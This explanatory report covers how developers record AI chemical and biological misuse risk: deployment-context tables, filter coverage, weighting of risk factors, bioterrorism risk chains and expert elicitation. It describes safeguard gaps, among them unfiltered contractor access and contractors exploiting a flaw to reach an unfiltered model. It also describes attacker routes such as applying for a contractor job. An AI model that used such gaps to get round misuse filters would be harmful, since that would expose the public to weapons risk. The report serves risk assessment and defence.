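The conversations were short, but that is also only partly reassuring. The 133 million exchanges among 50,000 people average about 2,660 per person, so one person could have had many short conversations. Anthropic argued in February that an attacker would probably need dozens of answers over weeks or months. The total help each person received would be a better test for that pattern than the length of a typical conversation.

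An outside review did not resolve these doubts. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined a different part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version and described their review as relatively lightweight.

Anthropic now rates the risk that its models posed in February as "low", up from the "very low but not negligible" it originally published. Its August rating for chemical and biological weapons is "low but not negligible", according to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026). A review found no misuse, but the rating reflects what could have happened under the protections in place, and removing the filters for 50,000 people made misuse easier whether or not anyone attempted it. Anthropic also thought the discovery made it more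 likely that it had other similar problems it did not know about.

The February rating failed because Anthropic "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". More careful work on the contexts it did consider would not have helped, but counting exchanges might have. A developer can compare the number of exchanges its models handle with the number its filters screen. Every unscreened exchange must belong either to a known exemption or to a context missing from the list. Over those eleven months, the contractor platforms would have accounted for a difference of about 133 million exchanges.

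A second failure on the same platforms created an unplanned deployment context. A few contractors exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no biological filters blocking its answers. Anthropic received an outside tip in April 2026 and contained the incident within 90 minutes, but the access had been open for several weeks. An entry on reversibility should therefore record both how quickly the developer can shut off access and how long it would probably take to notice the need to do so.

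### Comparing safeguards

To compare two contexts, a reader needs to know whether the filter is on, what share of traffic it covers, and what share of harmful requests it stops when it is running. Suppose a filter covers 95% of traffic and stops 98% of the harmful requests it screens. If harmful requests are equally common in filtered and unfiltered traffic, it stops about 93% of all harmful requests. If half of them come from the 5% of traffic without a filter, it stops only 49%. Tests of the filter alone would give 98% in both cases. Anthropic's contractor gap was a failure of coverage, which such tests can't detect.

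To measure coverage, a team can send the same harmless test requests, designed to trigger the filter, through every context and check that each request produces a block, an alert and a log entry. The testers should use accounts like those of ordinary users, because a test on a specially prepared account might miss a setting that turns the filter off for everyone else.

Comparisons should also identify who tested the safeguards, because readers could otherwise mistake weak testing for strong protection. Thezvi concludes from the August report that the UK AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. A context that the institute has tested may therefore have more known weaknesses than one that only less skilled testers have examined, even if the filters are identical.

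Vetting and filtering are harder to compare because they work at different points. Assessors can imagine the same attacker in each context and judge how likely that person is to get access, then to get useful help, and then to continue for several weeks unnoticed. In a vetted programme, getting access may be difficult, but an attacker who succeeds may meet little further resistance. On a public service, access is easy, so protection depends mostly on the filter. Recording the three answers separately shows where a context depends on a single safeguard, which rating both contexts "strong" would hide.

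### A context table for Model M

In this invented example, Model M's team began with two contexts, the public service and the vetted-researcher programme. After going through the inventory, it had six rows.

| Context | Who has access | Safeguards running | Tools | Logging | Reversibility | Judged risk | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public service, English | About 2.4 million expected users | All filters | Web search | Conversations and alerts | Access off within 1 hour | Low | Low: assumes attackers need weeks of help |
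| Public service, other languages | About 600,000 expected users | All filters, tested in 3 languages | Web search | Conversations and alerts | Access off within 1 hour | Low | Very low: most languages untested |
| Vetted researchers | 380 approved users | Reduced filters; identity and employer checks | None | Conversations and alerts | Access off within 1 hour | Low | Low: nobody has tested the vetting |
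| Researchers with design software (pilot) | 20 approved users | Reduced filters; a person approves each run | Biological design software | Conversations only | Access off within 1 hour; users keep finished designs | Moderate | Very low: no trial with the software |
| Contractors who rate answers | 2,000 people screened by outside firms | None | None | Conversations only | Access off within 1 day | Moderate | Low: screening standards unknown |
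| Staff | 900 employees | All filters, except for 40 capability testers | Web search and coding tools | Conversations and alerts | Access off within 1 hour | Low | Moderate: small, known group |

According to a note under the table, the developer has no plan to publish the model weights, and the ratings would not apply if it published them.

Summarizing these rows as "low on average" would mislead readers. More than 99.9% of users are in contexts with a low rating, so an average weighted by users describes almost only the public service. Attackers may not be spread across contexts the way ordinary users are, because they can seek out the weakest one. For example, an attacker who learned that contractors had no filters could apply for a job.

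Giving each row equal weight creates another problem, because the result then depends on how finely the team divides the table. Four of the six rows are currently rated low. If the team split "other languages" into nine language groups with the same rating, 12 of 14 rows would be rated low, even though the model and its users had not changed.

The average risk across deployment contexts can fall even when the total risk rises. Suppose one context has a 0.1% chance of contributing to an attack in a given year and another has a 0.01% chance, for an average of 0.055%. If the developer opens a third context with a 0.001% chance, the average drops to 0.037%, even though the new context adds another way to misuse the model.

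The separate rows also give the chief executive better options. The developer can turn on the contractors' filters immediately and postpone the software pilot until someone has tested it, without delaying the public service. If the record needs a one-line summary before that test, it could be "Moderate for contractors and the software pilot, low elsewhere, with very low confidence for the pilot and for languages other than English."

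## How should the weighting of risk factors be recorded?

Model M's context table rates the contractor platform "moderate" and the vetted-researcher programme "low". It lists the safeguards, tools and logs in each context, but it doesn't show how much each of them counted. A reader who thinks the vetting is worthless can't tell whether "low" would survive that opinion. The table leaves out the *weight* of each risk factor, which is how much the factor counts in the overall judgement relative to the others. (Keynes used "weight" for something else, the amount of evidence behind a probability.)

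### Same scores, different answers

Suppose the team wants to know whether Model M, offered only to vetted researchers, is riskier than a rival's weaker model that anyone can use after an identity check. The team scores both models from 1 to 5 for capability, ease of access and the number of capable actors who might misuse such a model. Model M gets 5, 1 and 3, and the rival's model gets 3 on all three.

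| Rule | Model M | Comparison model | Riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 3.0 | 3.0 | Neither |
| Weighted sum, weights 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 3.5 | 3.0 | Model M |
| Weighted sum, weights 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 2.5 | 3.0 | Comparison model |
| Product | 15 | 27 | Comparison model |
| Weakest link (lowest score) | 1 | 3 | Comparison model |

The team could reach any of the three possible answers without changing a single score.

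A *weighted sum* multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. This assumes that a high score on one factor can make up for a low score on another. With equal weights, Model M's two extra points for capability cancel its two missing points for access. That would be reasonable for two sources of advice, since an attacker who lacked one could use the other. It suits capability and access poorly, because someone who can't access the model gains nothing from its capability.

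A *product* assumes that every factor is a necessary step. An attacker needs access, useful help and the means to act on it, and if any of these is missing, the risk by this route is zero. But scores from 1 to 5 only show order and have no zero, so a model that nobody could use would still score 1 for access, and its product could be as high as 25. A product suits a chain of necessary steps when each step is given an actual quantity, such as its probability of success if the earlier steps succeeded.

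Adding the scores is sometimes the right way to represent such a chain. Suppose each extra point for access stands for ten times as many users, and each point on the other scales also multiplies the risk by ten. The sum then ranks the models correctly, with both tied at 9 points. Multiplying the scores would wrongly put the comparison model ahead. The record therefore has to include what one step on each scale means.

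If the team multiplies factor scores together instead of adding them, giving every capability score a weight of 2 doubles every model's product and leaves the ranking unchanged. To make capability count for more, the team would have to raise the capability scores to a power, for example by squaring them.

The *weakest-link rule* uses only the lowest score, on the assumption that the hardest obstacle decides the outcome. It suits a team that is confident it has identified that obstacle. Its drawback is that it can hide changes in the other scores. Model M would score 1 whether its capability was 2 or 5, so assessors would get no warning as the model became more capable while the vetting stayed the same.

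When an attacker can choose between models or deployment contexts, the easiest route matters most. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) measured how often 52 leading models refuse dangerous biological questions. They point out that the best model's 96% refusal rate matters far less if an attacker can easily get a comparably capable model that refuses 6% of these questions.

Assessors can also make an *overall judgement* without a formula. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, assigns risk tiers by how capability, accessibility and possible consequences interact. The effect of one factor depends on the level of another, which a weighted sum cannot express. The National Academies' *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018) is more structured. It uses four factors and describes the information that assessors should consider under each. The factors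 are how usable the technology is, how usable the result would be as a weapon, what the actors would need, and how far others could mitigate the harm. This structure makes it harder to forget a factor, but two assessors can record the same information under each factor and still weigh the factors differently.

None of these rules works well if the factors overlap. For example, a more capable model turns some people who lacked the skill into capable actors. If the team raises the scores for both capability and actors for this reason, it counts the same change twice. It could avoid this by defining "actors" as people who already have the motive and materials, regardless of how much a model helps them.

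### A weight needs a range

A weighting such as "access matters twice as much as capability" has no definite meaning until the team says how much access and how much capability. Expanding access from 380 vetted users to 400 makes a trivial difference, while letting anyone download the model may matter more than anything else in the assessment.

Decision analysts set weights with *swing weighting*, which Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards describe in *Decision Analysis and Behavioral Research* (1986). The team first defines the low-risk and high-risk ends of each factor's scale. It then imagines a model at the low-risk end of every scale and asks which single factor, moved to its high-risk end, would add the most risk. That swing gets 100 points. The team rates the other swings against it, then divides each rating by the total to get the weights.

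The numbers in this example for Model M are invented. Access ranges from a few hundred vetted users to model weights that anyone can download. Capability ranges from no better than a textbook to guiding a novice through most of the proxy tasks. The number of actors ranges from a handful to several thousand. The team gives the swing in access 100 points, capability 80 and actors 20. Dividing by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5 for access, 0.4 for capability and 0.1 for actors. If each step on a scale adds the same amount of risk, Model M scores 2.8 and the comparison model 3.0.

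Suppose the team decides that downloads are irrelevant to its question and shortens the access scale, so that the comparison model's level of access, which used to score 3, now scores 5. If the team keeps the old weights, the comparison model's overall score rises from 3.0 to 4.0 while Model M's stays at 2.8. Changing the scale has widened the gap from 0.2 to 1.2, even though neither model has changed.

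Asking the swing question again prevents this. The shorter swing in access adds only half as much risk, so it gets 50 points instead of 100. The weights become about 0.33 for access, 0.53 for capability and 0.13 for actors, and the scores are 3.4 for Model M and 3.7 for the comparison model. Capability now has the largest weight. The assessors' view of how dangerous each model is hasn't changed, but a reader who saw only the two sets of weights would probably think it had.

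Swing weights are still judgements. The method ensures that everyone answers the same question, but it can't show that a weight of 80 is better than a weight of 60. It also applies only to weighted sums, so the team first has to believe that adding the factor scores is reasonable.

### Failures of earlier scoring methods

Many organisations combine just two factors in a *risk matrix*, a grid with likelihood along one side, severity along the other, and a colour or rating in each cell. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed mathematically that such grids can give the smaller of two risks a higher rating.

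A risk matrix can rate the smaller of two risks as worse. Suppose one row covers annual probabilities from 0.1% to 1%, the next row covers 1% to 10%, and one column covers harm to between 100 and 10,000 people. Risk A has a 0.9% chance of harming 9,000 people, an average of 81 people a year. Risk B has a 1.1% chance of harming 110 people, an average of about 1.2 a year. Both fall in the same column, but B is in the higher row, so a matrix that rates the two cells differently will rate B as worse, even though A harms about 67 times as many people on average.

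Cox found that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, for example fewer than 10%. When likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, so that likelier risks tend to be milder, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. This case matters to AI developers because they deliberately create a similar pattern when they put the tightest access limits on their most capable models.

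Cox worked out conditions under which every risk in the top category of a risk matrix is larger than every risk in the bottom one. A matrix that meets these conditions can support that comparison, but it can't reliably order the risks in between.

More elaborate mathematics doesn't necessarily help. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security ranked 28 biological agents using a large model that combined experts' probabilities for the many steps of a possible attack. The National Research Council reviewed the assessment in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change* (2008) and found mathematical and statistical mistakes, needless complexity and far more detail than the data could support. It advised the department not to base decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected these problems.

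Two of their criticisms apply directly to weights. One is that the department had assigned fixed probabilities to attackers' choices, but intelligent attackers respond to defences. A weight can go out of date for the same reason. If a developer tightens access to one model, attackers may turn to another, and the number of capable actors then matters more for the second model than it did before.

The department had also *normalised* its results, reporting each agent's risk relative to the rest. This hides the overall level of risk. If every risk fell by half, each agent's share of the total would stay the same and a reader would see no improvement. The same would happen if a developer ranked its deployment contexts by their share of total risk.

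### Do exact weights matter?

The psychologist Robyn Dawes gave teams a reason to spend less time arguing about weights. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), he compared ways of combining the same information to make predictions. In one example, human judges predicted the grades of graduate students at the University of Illinois, and their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades, where 1 would be perfect. Predictions using weights fitted by statistical regression reached 0.57 on new cases, and those using equal weights reached 0.60.

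Equal weights also predicted faculty ratings of students better than fitted weights did (0.48 against 0.38), but they were worse at distinguishing neurosis from psychosis (0.34 against 0.46). Dawes concluded that choosing the right variables, and knowing whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, usually matters more than weighting them precisely.

One reason is that fitted weights reflect chance patterns in the sample that don't repeat in new cases. The other is that good predictors tend to be correlated. A student with high test scores usually has good earlier grades too, so most reasonable weights rank students in much the same order.

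Neither reason applies easily to CB misuse risk. Nobody has fitted weights to a record of AI-assisted attacks, so there are no overfitted weights for equal weights to outperform. Dawes could also check every method against grades or diagnoses, whereas an assessor who weights capability and access equally will probably never find out whether those weights predicted anything. The factors may also not be positively correlated. Model M, for example, has high capability and low access, and in such a case the ranking depends on the weights, as the first table showed.

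Equal weights also need a reason. If a team gives each of three factors a weight of one third, it is claiming that all three swings add the same risk. Dawes first put his variables on a common statistical scale, using how much each varied across the cases, but a team with two models and three invented scales has too few cases to do this. Equal weights are still useful as a check. If they lead to a different conclusion from the chosen weights, the team should record what justifies its choice.

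### How existing tools weight factors

The *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools*, produced by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe, scores specialist software that designs or analyses biological molecules and systems. According to Zakaria's (2026) slides, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, the researchers found 1,131 tools in eight categories and selected 57 for assessment. They judged each tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and its maturity and availability, then combined the results into a composite score. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, 13 tools scored "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 scored "Amber", meaning they warranted case-by-case follow-up.

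Zakaria's slides list the factors in the score but give no weights or formula. A reader with only the slides can't tell whether a very capable tool that few people can obtain would rank above a moderately capable one that anyone can download. Comparing Model M with the comparison model raises the same question.

The missing rule also affects how to read one of the Index's most striking results. Over 60% of the tools in its top category are open source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives matching figures from a study of leading tools: 23% had high misuse potential because of their capabilities and accessibility, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. Readers might take this to mean that the most dangerous tools happen to be the most open. But availability is one of the things that raises a tool's score, so open tools would be over-represented at the top even if openness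 had nothing to do with capability. How much of the 60% comes from the scoring depends on the weight of availability. (The decimal in 61.5% adds nothing, since it matches 8 tools out of 13.)

Outsiders can't check the scores tool by tool because the Index doesn't name the 57 tools. Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, a paper from a weekend research event, interpret this as a deliberate choice to avoid helping people misuse the tools. That is a good reason to withhold names, but it would not justify withholding weights, which don't identify any tool. Manlangit and colleagues have already built on the ranking, choosing to study protein engineering because the Index had flagged more tools for immediate action there than in any other category.

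RAND is developing a successor that will include a calculator for developers. They will enter a tool's characteristics and their deployment plans, and receive a rating with suggested safeguards. RAND stresses that the result will not be a safety certificate. A developer could still try different inputs until the rating improved, so an assessment record that cites such a calculator should include its version and the inputs and results of every run.

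RAND also has a risk-scoring tool for AI-enabled biological design, which Williams, Del Castello and colleagues published in February 2026. As Marshall and colleagues summarize it, one component assesses the actor's capacity and the other scores risk factors in the biological modification. This separation is useful because AI could change either component, by making the actor more capable or by making a more harmful design possible. Anyone applying a two-part score still has to know how the parts combine. A highly skilled actor making a harmless change would get a middling score if the parts were averaged, but a score of zero if they were multiplied and harmless changes were scored as zero.

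A score from either tool shouldn't be entered directly as the capability risk factor in Model M's record. The Global Risk Index already includes availability, and the other tool already includes the actor, so the team would count these twice if it added its own scores for access and actors.

SaferAI, a non-profit, offers a better model of disclosure in a different field. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' safety policies on 65 weighted criteria. They published all 780 scores, each with supporting quotations and their reasoning, so readers who disagree with the weights can apply their own.

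Readers can roughly check how much the weights matter even from summary figures. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting the best practice found anywhere in the group would score 54% overall, with 75% for governance, 54% for risk treatment, 47% for risk identification and 39% for risk analysis. The simple average of the four is also 54%. With the remaining weight split equally among the other areas, giving governance half the weight would raise the overall score to about 61%, while giving risk analysis half would lower it to about 49%. The median scores in the four areas range only from 16% to 21%, so the finding that most companies fall far short of the best existing practice doesn't depend on the weights.

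### Weighing the evidence as a whole

The leading developers consider their evidence on CB misuse risk together and report a category, not a composite score. Marshall and colleagues summarize several judgements from late 2025 and the first half of 2026. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 could plausibly help people with basic technical backgrounds but did not cross the CB-2 threshold. OpenAI kept GPT-5.5 at its High level. Google DeepMind put Gemini 3 Pro below its critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but the model reached a lower alert threshold and the company still applied precautionary safeguards.

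An overall judgement lets assessors treat a strong benchmark score as unimportant when a laboratory trial has shown that the skill doesn't transfer, whereas a fixed formula would still add the points. It also avoids arithmetic on scores that only show rank order.

The weakness of weighting risk factors by judgment alone is inconsistency. Dawes reported that when researchers built a formula to imitate the weights implied by the Illinois judges' predictions of students' grades, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.50 with the actual grades, compared with 0.33 for the judges' own. The formula used no information that the judges lacked, but it applied the same weights every time. A release committee that meets every few months, with different members and under commercial pressure, could easily be inconsistent too.

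Hidden weights, like other mistakes, carry over when a developer judges a new model by comparing it with an old one. Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.7 effectively unchanged from Opus 4.6 in biological risk, and thought Opus 4.8 without safeguards would probably match or exceed 4.7.

A developer's policy could limit this freedom by stating in advance how much risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining such a tolerance, and that many thresholds used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Under wording this vague, a committee can change the weights, or what counts as acceptable, without visibly departing from the policy.

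Assessors who use no formula can still show which factors mattered. Before they discuss the case, each can name the factor or piece of evidence that influenced them most. The team can then change one item at a time and ask whether the conclusion would stand. For example, they could ask whether Model M's vetted-researcher programme would still be rated "low" if outside testers had got two false applicants through the vetting, and separately whether it would be if the model had scored 3 for capability. If the first change would alter the rating and the second wouldn't, the rating depends mainly on access, whatever the assessors believe about their own weights.

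### Recording the weights for Model M

Before recording any weights, the team should check whether it needs them. If one model scores at least as high as another on every factor, and higher on at least one, no set of positive weights can rank the first below the second, so the team doesn't need to debate weights to compare them.

Ranking Model M against the comparison model requires weights, but not precise ones. The two models have the same score for actors, so that factor doesn't affect their ranking in a weighted sum. Model M scores two points higher for capability and two points lower for access, so it ranks as riskier only if capability has the larger weight. The team therefore only has to defend which of those two factors matters more. Recording "0.43 for access" would be false precision, because any weight larger than capability's gives the same ranking.

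The fictional entry could look like this, with all details invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | Model M, offered only to vetted researchers, is no riskier than the comparison model. |
| Rule | Overall judgement, checked against a weighted sum and a product. The team did not rely on the sum alone, because high capability cannot make up for a lack of access. |
| Order of importance | Access, then capability, then actors |
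| Ranges | Access: a few hundred vetted users to downloadable weights. Capability: no better than a textbook to guiding a novice through most proxy tasks. Actors: a handful to several thousand people with motive and materials. |
| Reason | Across these ranges, the team expects wider access to add more risk than greater capability. No data support this directly. |
| Set by | Head of threat modelling and two outside biosecurity specialists. One specialist put capability first. |
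| Set when | 2 March, before the team had any test results for Model M. Not changed since. |
| Reversed by | In the weighted sum, any weights that put capability above access. In the product, an access score of 2 instead of 1. |

The date matters because these two models tie under equal weights, so anyone who already knew the scores could choose the winner by adjusting the weights slightly. A team may have a good reason to change its weights later, such as discovering that a safeguard covers fewer users than it thought. It should then keep the original weights in the record and report the conclusion under both sets.

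The specialist's dissent belongs in the entry because adopting it would reverse the result. If both specialists had agreed on the order and differed only on whether to give access a weight of 0.5 or 0.6, the team could have left their disagreement out.

The last field also helps identify which assumption to test next. With an access score of 2, Model M's product would be 30, above the comparison model's 27. The score of 1 assumes that the vetting works, which nobody has tested. The chief executive would probably learn more from sending some false applications through the programme than from another meeting about weights.

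## When should the record contain a probability, and how is it built?

A probability can show whether the risk from a model is 1 in 100 a year or 1 in 100,000. Weights can't show this, though they can rank Model M above or below a rival's model. Assessors have no list of AI-assisted epidemics from which to calculate a frequency, so they usually build the probability as a *risk chain*. They name the steps that would all have to happen, estimate the probability of each one and multiply. The result belongs in the record if a reader could see the separate estimates, replace one and see how the result changes.

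### From a trial result to an annual risk

Suppose a trial found that AI enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to make a known virus. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, built a chain of estimates to work out how much likelier this would make an epidemic. The chain covers only deliberate epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people and are started by one to five people without the backing of a state or terrorist organisation. Larger groups, state programmes and non-contagious weapons would need separate chains.

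The chain has six inputs. The table shows five of them, with Righetti's central estimates for a world without the AI help in question.

| Input | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | Science graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make a known virus in a laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Share of those who would also overcome practical obstacles, such as avoiding the police | 65% | 26% | 26% |
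| Share who would try in a given year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Multiplying down each column and adding the three results gives a probability of about 0.15% a year. The PhDs account for roughly three quarters of this, although they make up less than 0.1% of the people. Multiplying the total probability by the sixth input, an average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, gives the expected harm.

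Righetti then supposed that two tests had shown AI raising science graduates' success in the laboratory by 10 percentage points and helping people write attack plans that expert judges rated satisfactory. His estimate of the annual probability rose to 1.0%. A recalculation from his central estimates shows that the laboratory trial would measure only part of what caused that rise.

| Change, added to those above it | Annual probability |
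|---|---|
| None | 0.15% |
| Science graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.5% |
| PhDs' success rises to 40% and other people's to 1% | 0.7% |
| Science graduates and other people become twice as likely to try | 1.1% |

Almost half of the increase comes from the last row. Righetti reasoned that more people would attempt an attack if they knew AI had improved their chances. This is plausible, but no capability test can measure it. One of his reviewers considered raising these figures and decided that doing so was "too speculative".

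The share who would try is also the input with the least evidence. Righetti estimated about 0.01 attempts a year per million science graduates based on past cases, and about 0.1 based on a comparison with attempts to assassinate US presidents. He chose 0.03, roughly the geometric mean of the two, with a range from 0.003 to 0.3. He thinks government agencies with private information could make a better estimate.

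Because Righetti published his inputs, readers can catch slips. His summary tables label the third row as the share "caught or stopped", but the figures produce roughly his total of 89,000 capable people only if they are success rates. His prose gives 50% for this input, while the tables use 26%. Using 50% would move the baseline only to about 0.19%. The web summary of GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives a different headline estimate, a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, so anyone who quotes the estimate has to specify the version.

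### How wide the ranges are

Righetti asked six subject-matter experts and five *superforecasters* (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) to make their own estimates with the same chain. He advised them to spend about five hours on it. They gave a range for each input, saw the estimate the chain implied, and could give a different final answer. Afterwards they saw a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and could revise their own.

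| | Without the AI help | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Annual probability, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Annual probability, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year, Righetti | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Expected deaths a year, reviewers | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

The brackets contain 90% ranges. Righetti's headline figure of 12,000 additional expected deaths a year is the difference between 14,000 and 2,000. He puts the cost of those deaths at about $100 billion.

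The reviewers had read Righetti's draft before answering, so their medians support his estimates less strongly than they appear to. He acknowledges this trade-off between informing people and *anchoring* them (pulling their answers towards a number they have already seen).

The reviewers also disagreed more than the table suggests. Righetti built their combined ranges from the median of the individual lower ends and the median of the upper ends, so the most extreme reviewers could have given much more extreme estimates without changing the result. For some inputs, two reviewers' ranges didn't overlap. Uncertainty also grew along the chain, from about one order of magnitude for the number of capable people to two for the probability of an epidemic and three for deaths.

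*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a larger survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2025, provides a check from people who had not read Righetti's draft. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the risk that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert put this risk at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI models had reached several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test.

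Righetti had not seen the 0.3% when he made his own estimate, although he used other answers from the same survey for some of his inputs. The two baselines also measure different things, because the survey used a higher death-toll threshold and, as Righetti notes, included laboratory accidents.

The 1.5% applies only if the conditions hold, but it is easy to misquote as an overall forecast for 2028. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 40% chance that the conditions will hold, and puts the risk at 0.3% if they don't. The assessor's overall estimate is 0.4 × 1.5% + 0.6 × 0.3%, or about 0.8%. A record that cites a conditional probability has to include the condition and state whether the assessor thinks it has been met.

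Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's later study roughly doubled their estimate of outbreak risk, from 0.3% to 0.7%, when they assumed that 25% of novices succeeded at laboratory tasks with AI and 5% without it. In Righetti's chain, a smaller gain of 10 percentage points increases risk sevenfold. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tasks and outcomes differ and better advice for novice attackers would not cause more accidents by professionals. But the difference does suggest that many forecasters expect other obstacles to offset much of the improvement.

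### A chain for Model M

In this invented example, Model M's team multiplies three inputs to estimate the annual probability of a biological attack that would have failed without the model.

| Input | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 1 | 0.32 to 3.2 |
| Share of attempts in which the model's help is decisive | 1% | 0.32% to 3.2% |
| Share of those that get past every other barrier | 10% | 3.2% to 32% |

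Each range spans a factor of ten, from the median divided by √10 (about 3.2) to the median multiplied by √10. The team uses a *lognormal* distribution, a bell curve on a multiplicative scale, so an estimate is as likely to be three times too high as three times too low. The median result is 1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1% a year. (Strictly, this is an expected number of attacks, but at such low rates it is almost the same as the probability of at least one.)

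The range around 0.1% depends on something that the table leaves out. If the team has set one input too low, has it probably set the others too low as well? Let *r* be the correlation between the errors in any two inputs, measured on the logarithmic scale. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The 90% range then runs from the median divided by *F* to the median multiplied by *F*, where

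*F* = 10^(½ × √(3 + 6*r*)).

The ½ is there because √10 is 10 to the power ½. The 3 comes from the three inputs' own uncertainties, and the 6*r* comes from the three pairs of inputs, each of which counts twice in the variance of a sum. The mean is the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), where σ² is 0.49 × (3 + 6*r*).

| Correlation between errors | 90% range | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.014% to 0.73% | 0.2% |
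| 0.5 | 0.006% to 1.7% | 0.4% |
| 1 (move together) | 0.003% to 3% | 0.9% |

The three inputs and the median are the same in every row, but the upper end and the mean both rise more than fourfold from the first row to the last. Readers can't reproduce the range from a record that lists the inputs without the dependence between them.

For Model M, some positive correlation between errors in the estimates is likely. If the team has underestimated the model, the model's help will be decisive more often than estimated, and it will probably also help people past other barriers and attract more attempts. Errors can also be negatively correlated. If the team has counted too few attempts because it overlooked hopeless amateurs, its estimated success rate per attempt is probably too high.

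The inputs can also be dependent because of who the attackers are, and this kind of dependence changes the median. People for whom the model's help is decisive are mostly novices, who may be worse than average at everything else. The third input must therefore be the success rate of those people, not of everyone who tries. If it were 3% instead of 10%, the median would fall to 0.03%. Righetti adjusted in the other direction. He raised the success rate for the practical obstacles that follow difficult laboratory work, because someone who has succeeded at that work is probably unusually able or determined. He did this by judgement, without adding a correlation to the model. One reviewer replied that the two steps were "too intertwined" to separate.

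Most chains are too irregular for a formula, so assessors use *Monte Carlo simulation*. A computer draws a random value for each input, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The 5th and 95th percentiles of the results form the 90% range. A simple simulation draws each input separately, which treats the inputs as independent unless someone specifies a relationship between them. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists copulas, mathematical functions that specify how inputs move together, among the remedies. Righetti ran 100,000 simulations. More runs make the arithmetic more exact but add no evidence about attackers.

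A record should label every central figure as a median or a mean, because the two can differ widely. "Expected deaths" is a mean, but Righetti's figures of 2,000 and 14,000 deaths a year appear to be the medians of his simulations. If those results are roughly lognormal, his published ranges imply means about four times as high, and an increase nearer to 50,000 deaths a year than 12,000.

His two scenarios also share most of their inputs, including the number of would-be attackers, so a change in that number affects both results. For this reason, AI could still increase the risk in every simulation run even though the range with AI help starts at 0.15%, his central estimate without it. To find the range for the increase, a team has to subtract the two results within each run and then look at the spread of the differences.

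### Asking experts

At least one input in any such chain comes from expert opinion. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that cybersecurity experts can draw on decades of breach reports and databases of known vulnerabilities, while biosecurity panels have to reason about attacks that have never happened. The paper therefore recommends that these panels include specialists in biological weapons, people who work in biodefence, and people who can judge what a benchmark score means in practice.

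SaferAI, the non-profit that scored companies' safety policies, has gone furthest with cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) starts with baseline scenarios, in which attackers make little or no use of AI. SaferAI estimated these from case studies and threat intelligence, and one specialist checked each scenario. It then asked how benchmark results should change the inputs, and combined the answers by simulation. A biosecurity team could also settle the baseline first, which makes it harder to adjust later until the uplift looks acceptable. One specialist per scenario can correct mistakes, but it takes at least two to show where specialists disagree.

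SaferAI's framework also uses language models as simulated experts. The record should label their answers separately from human experts' answers. Ten copies of one model are likely to share the same mistakes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten people.

*Structured expert elicitation* means asking experts for numbers using procedures that limit bias and document how the numbers were produced. Roger Cooke's method, from his book *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), first tests the experts on seed questions whose true answers the organisers know or will soon learn. Experts usually answer each question with a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. For a well-calibrated expert, about 18 of 20 true answers should fall between the 5th and 95th percentiles. Experts whose ranges are accurate and narrow get more weight in the pooled result, and some experts get none.

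*A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation Using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, 2018) describes the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Experts answer privately, see one another's anonymous answers, discuss why they differ and then answer privately again. The organisers pool the second answers, typically by averaging them. The experts don't have to agree, so their individual answers still show the range of opinion. SaferAI used a two-round version for its cyber estimates and recorded the experts' reasons.

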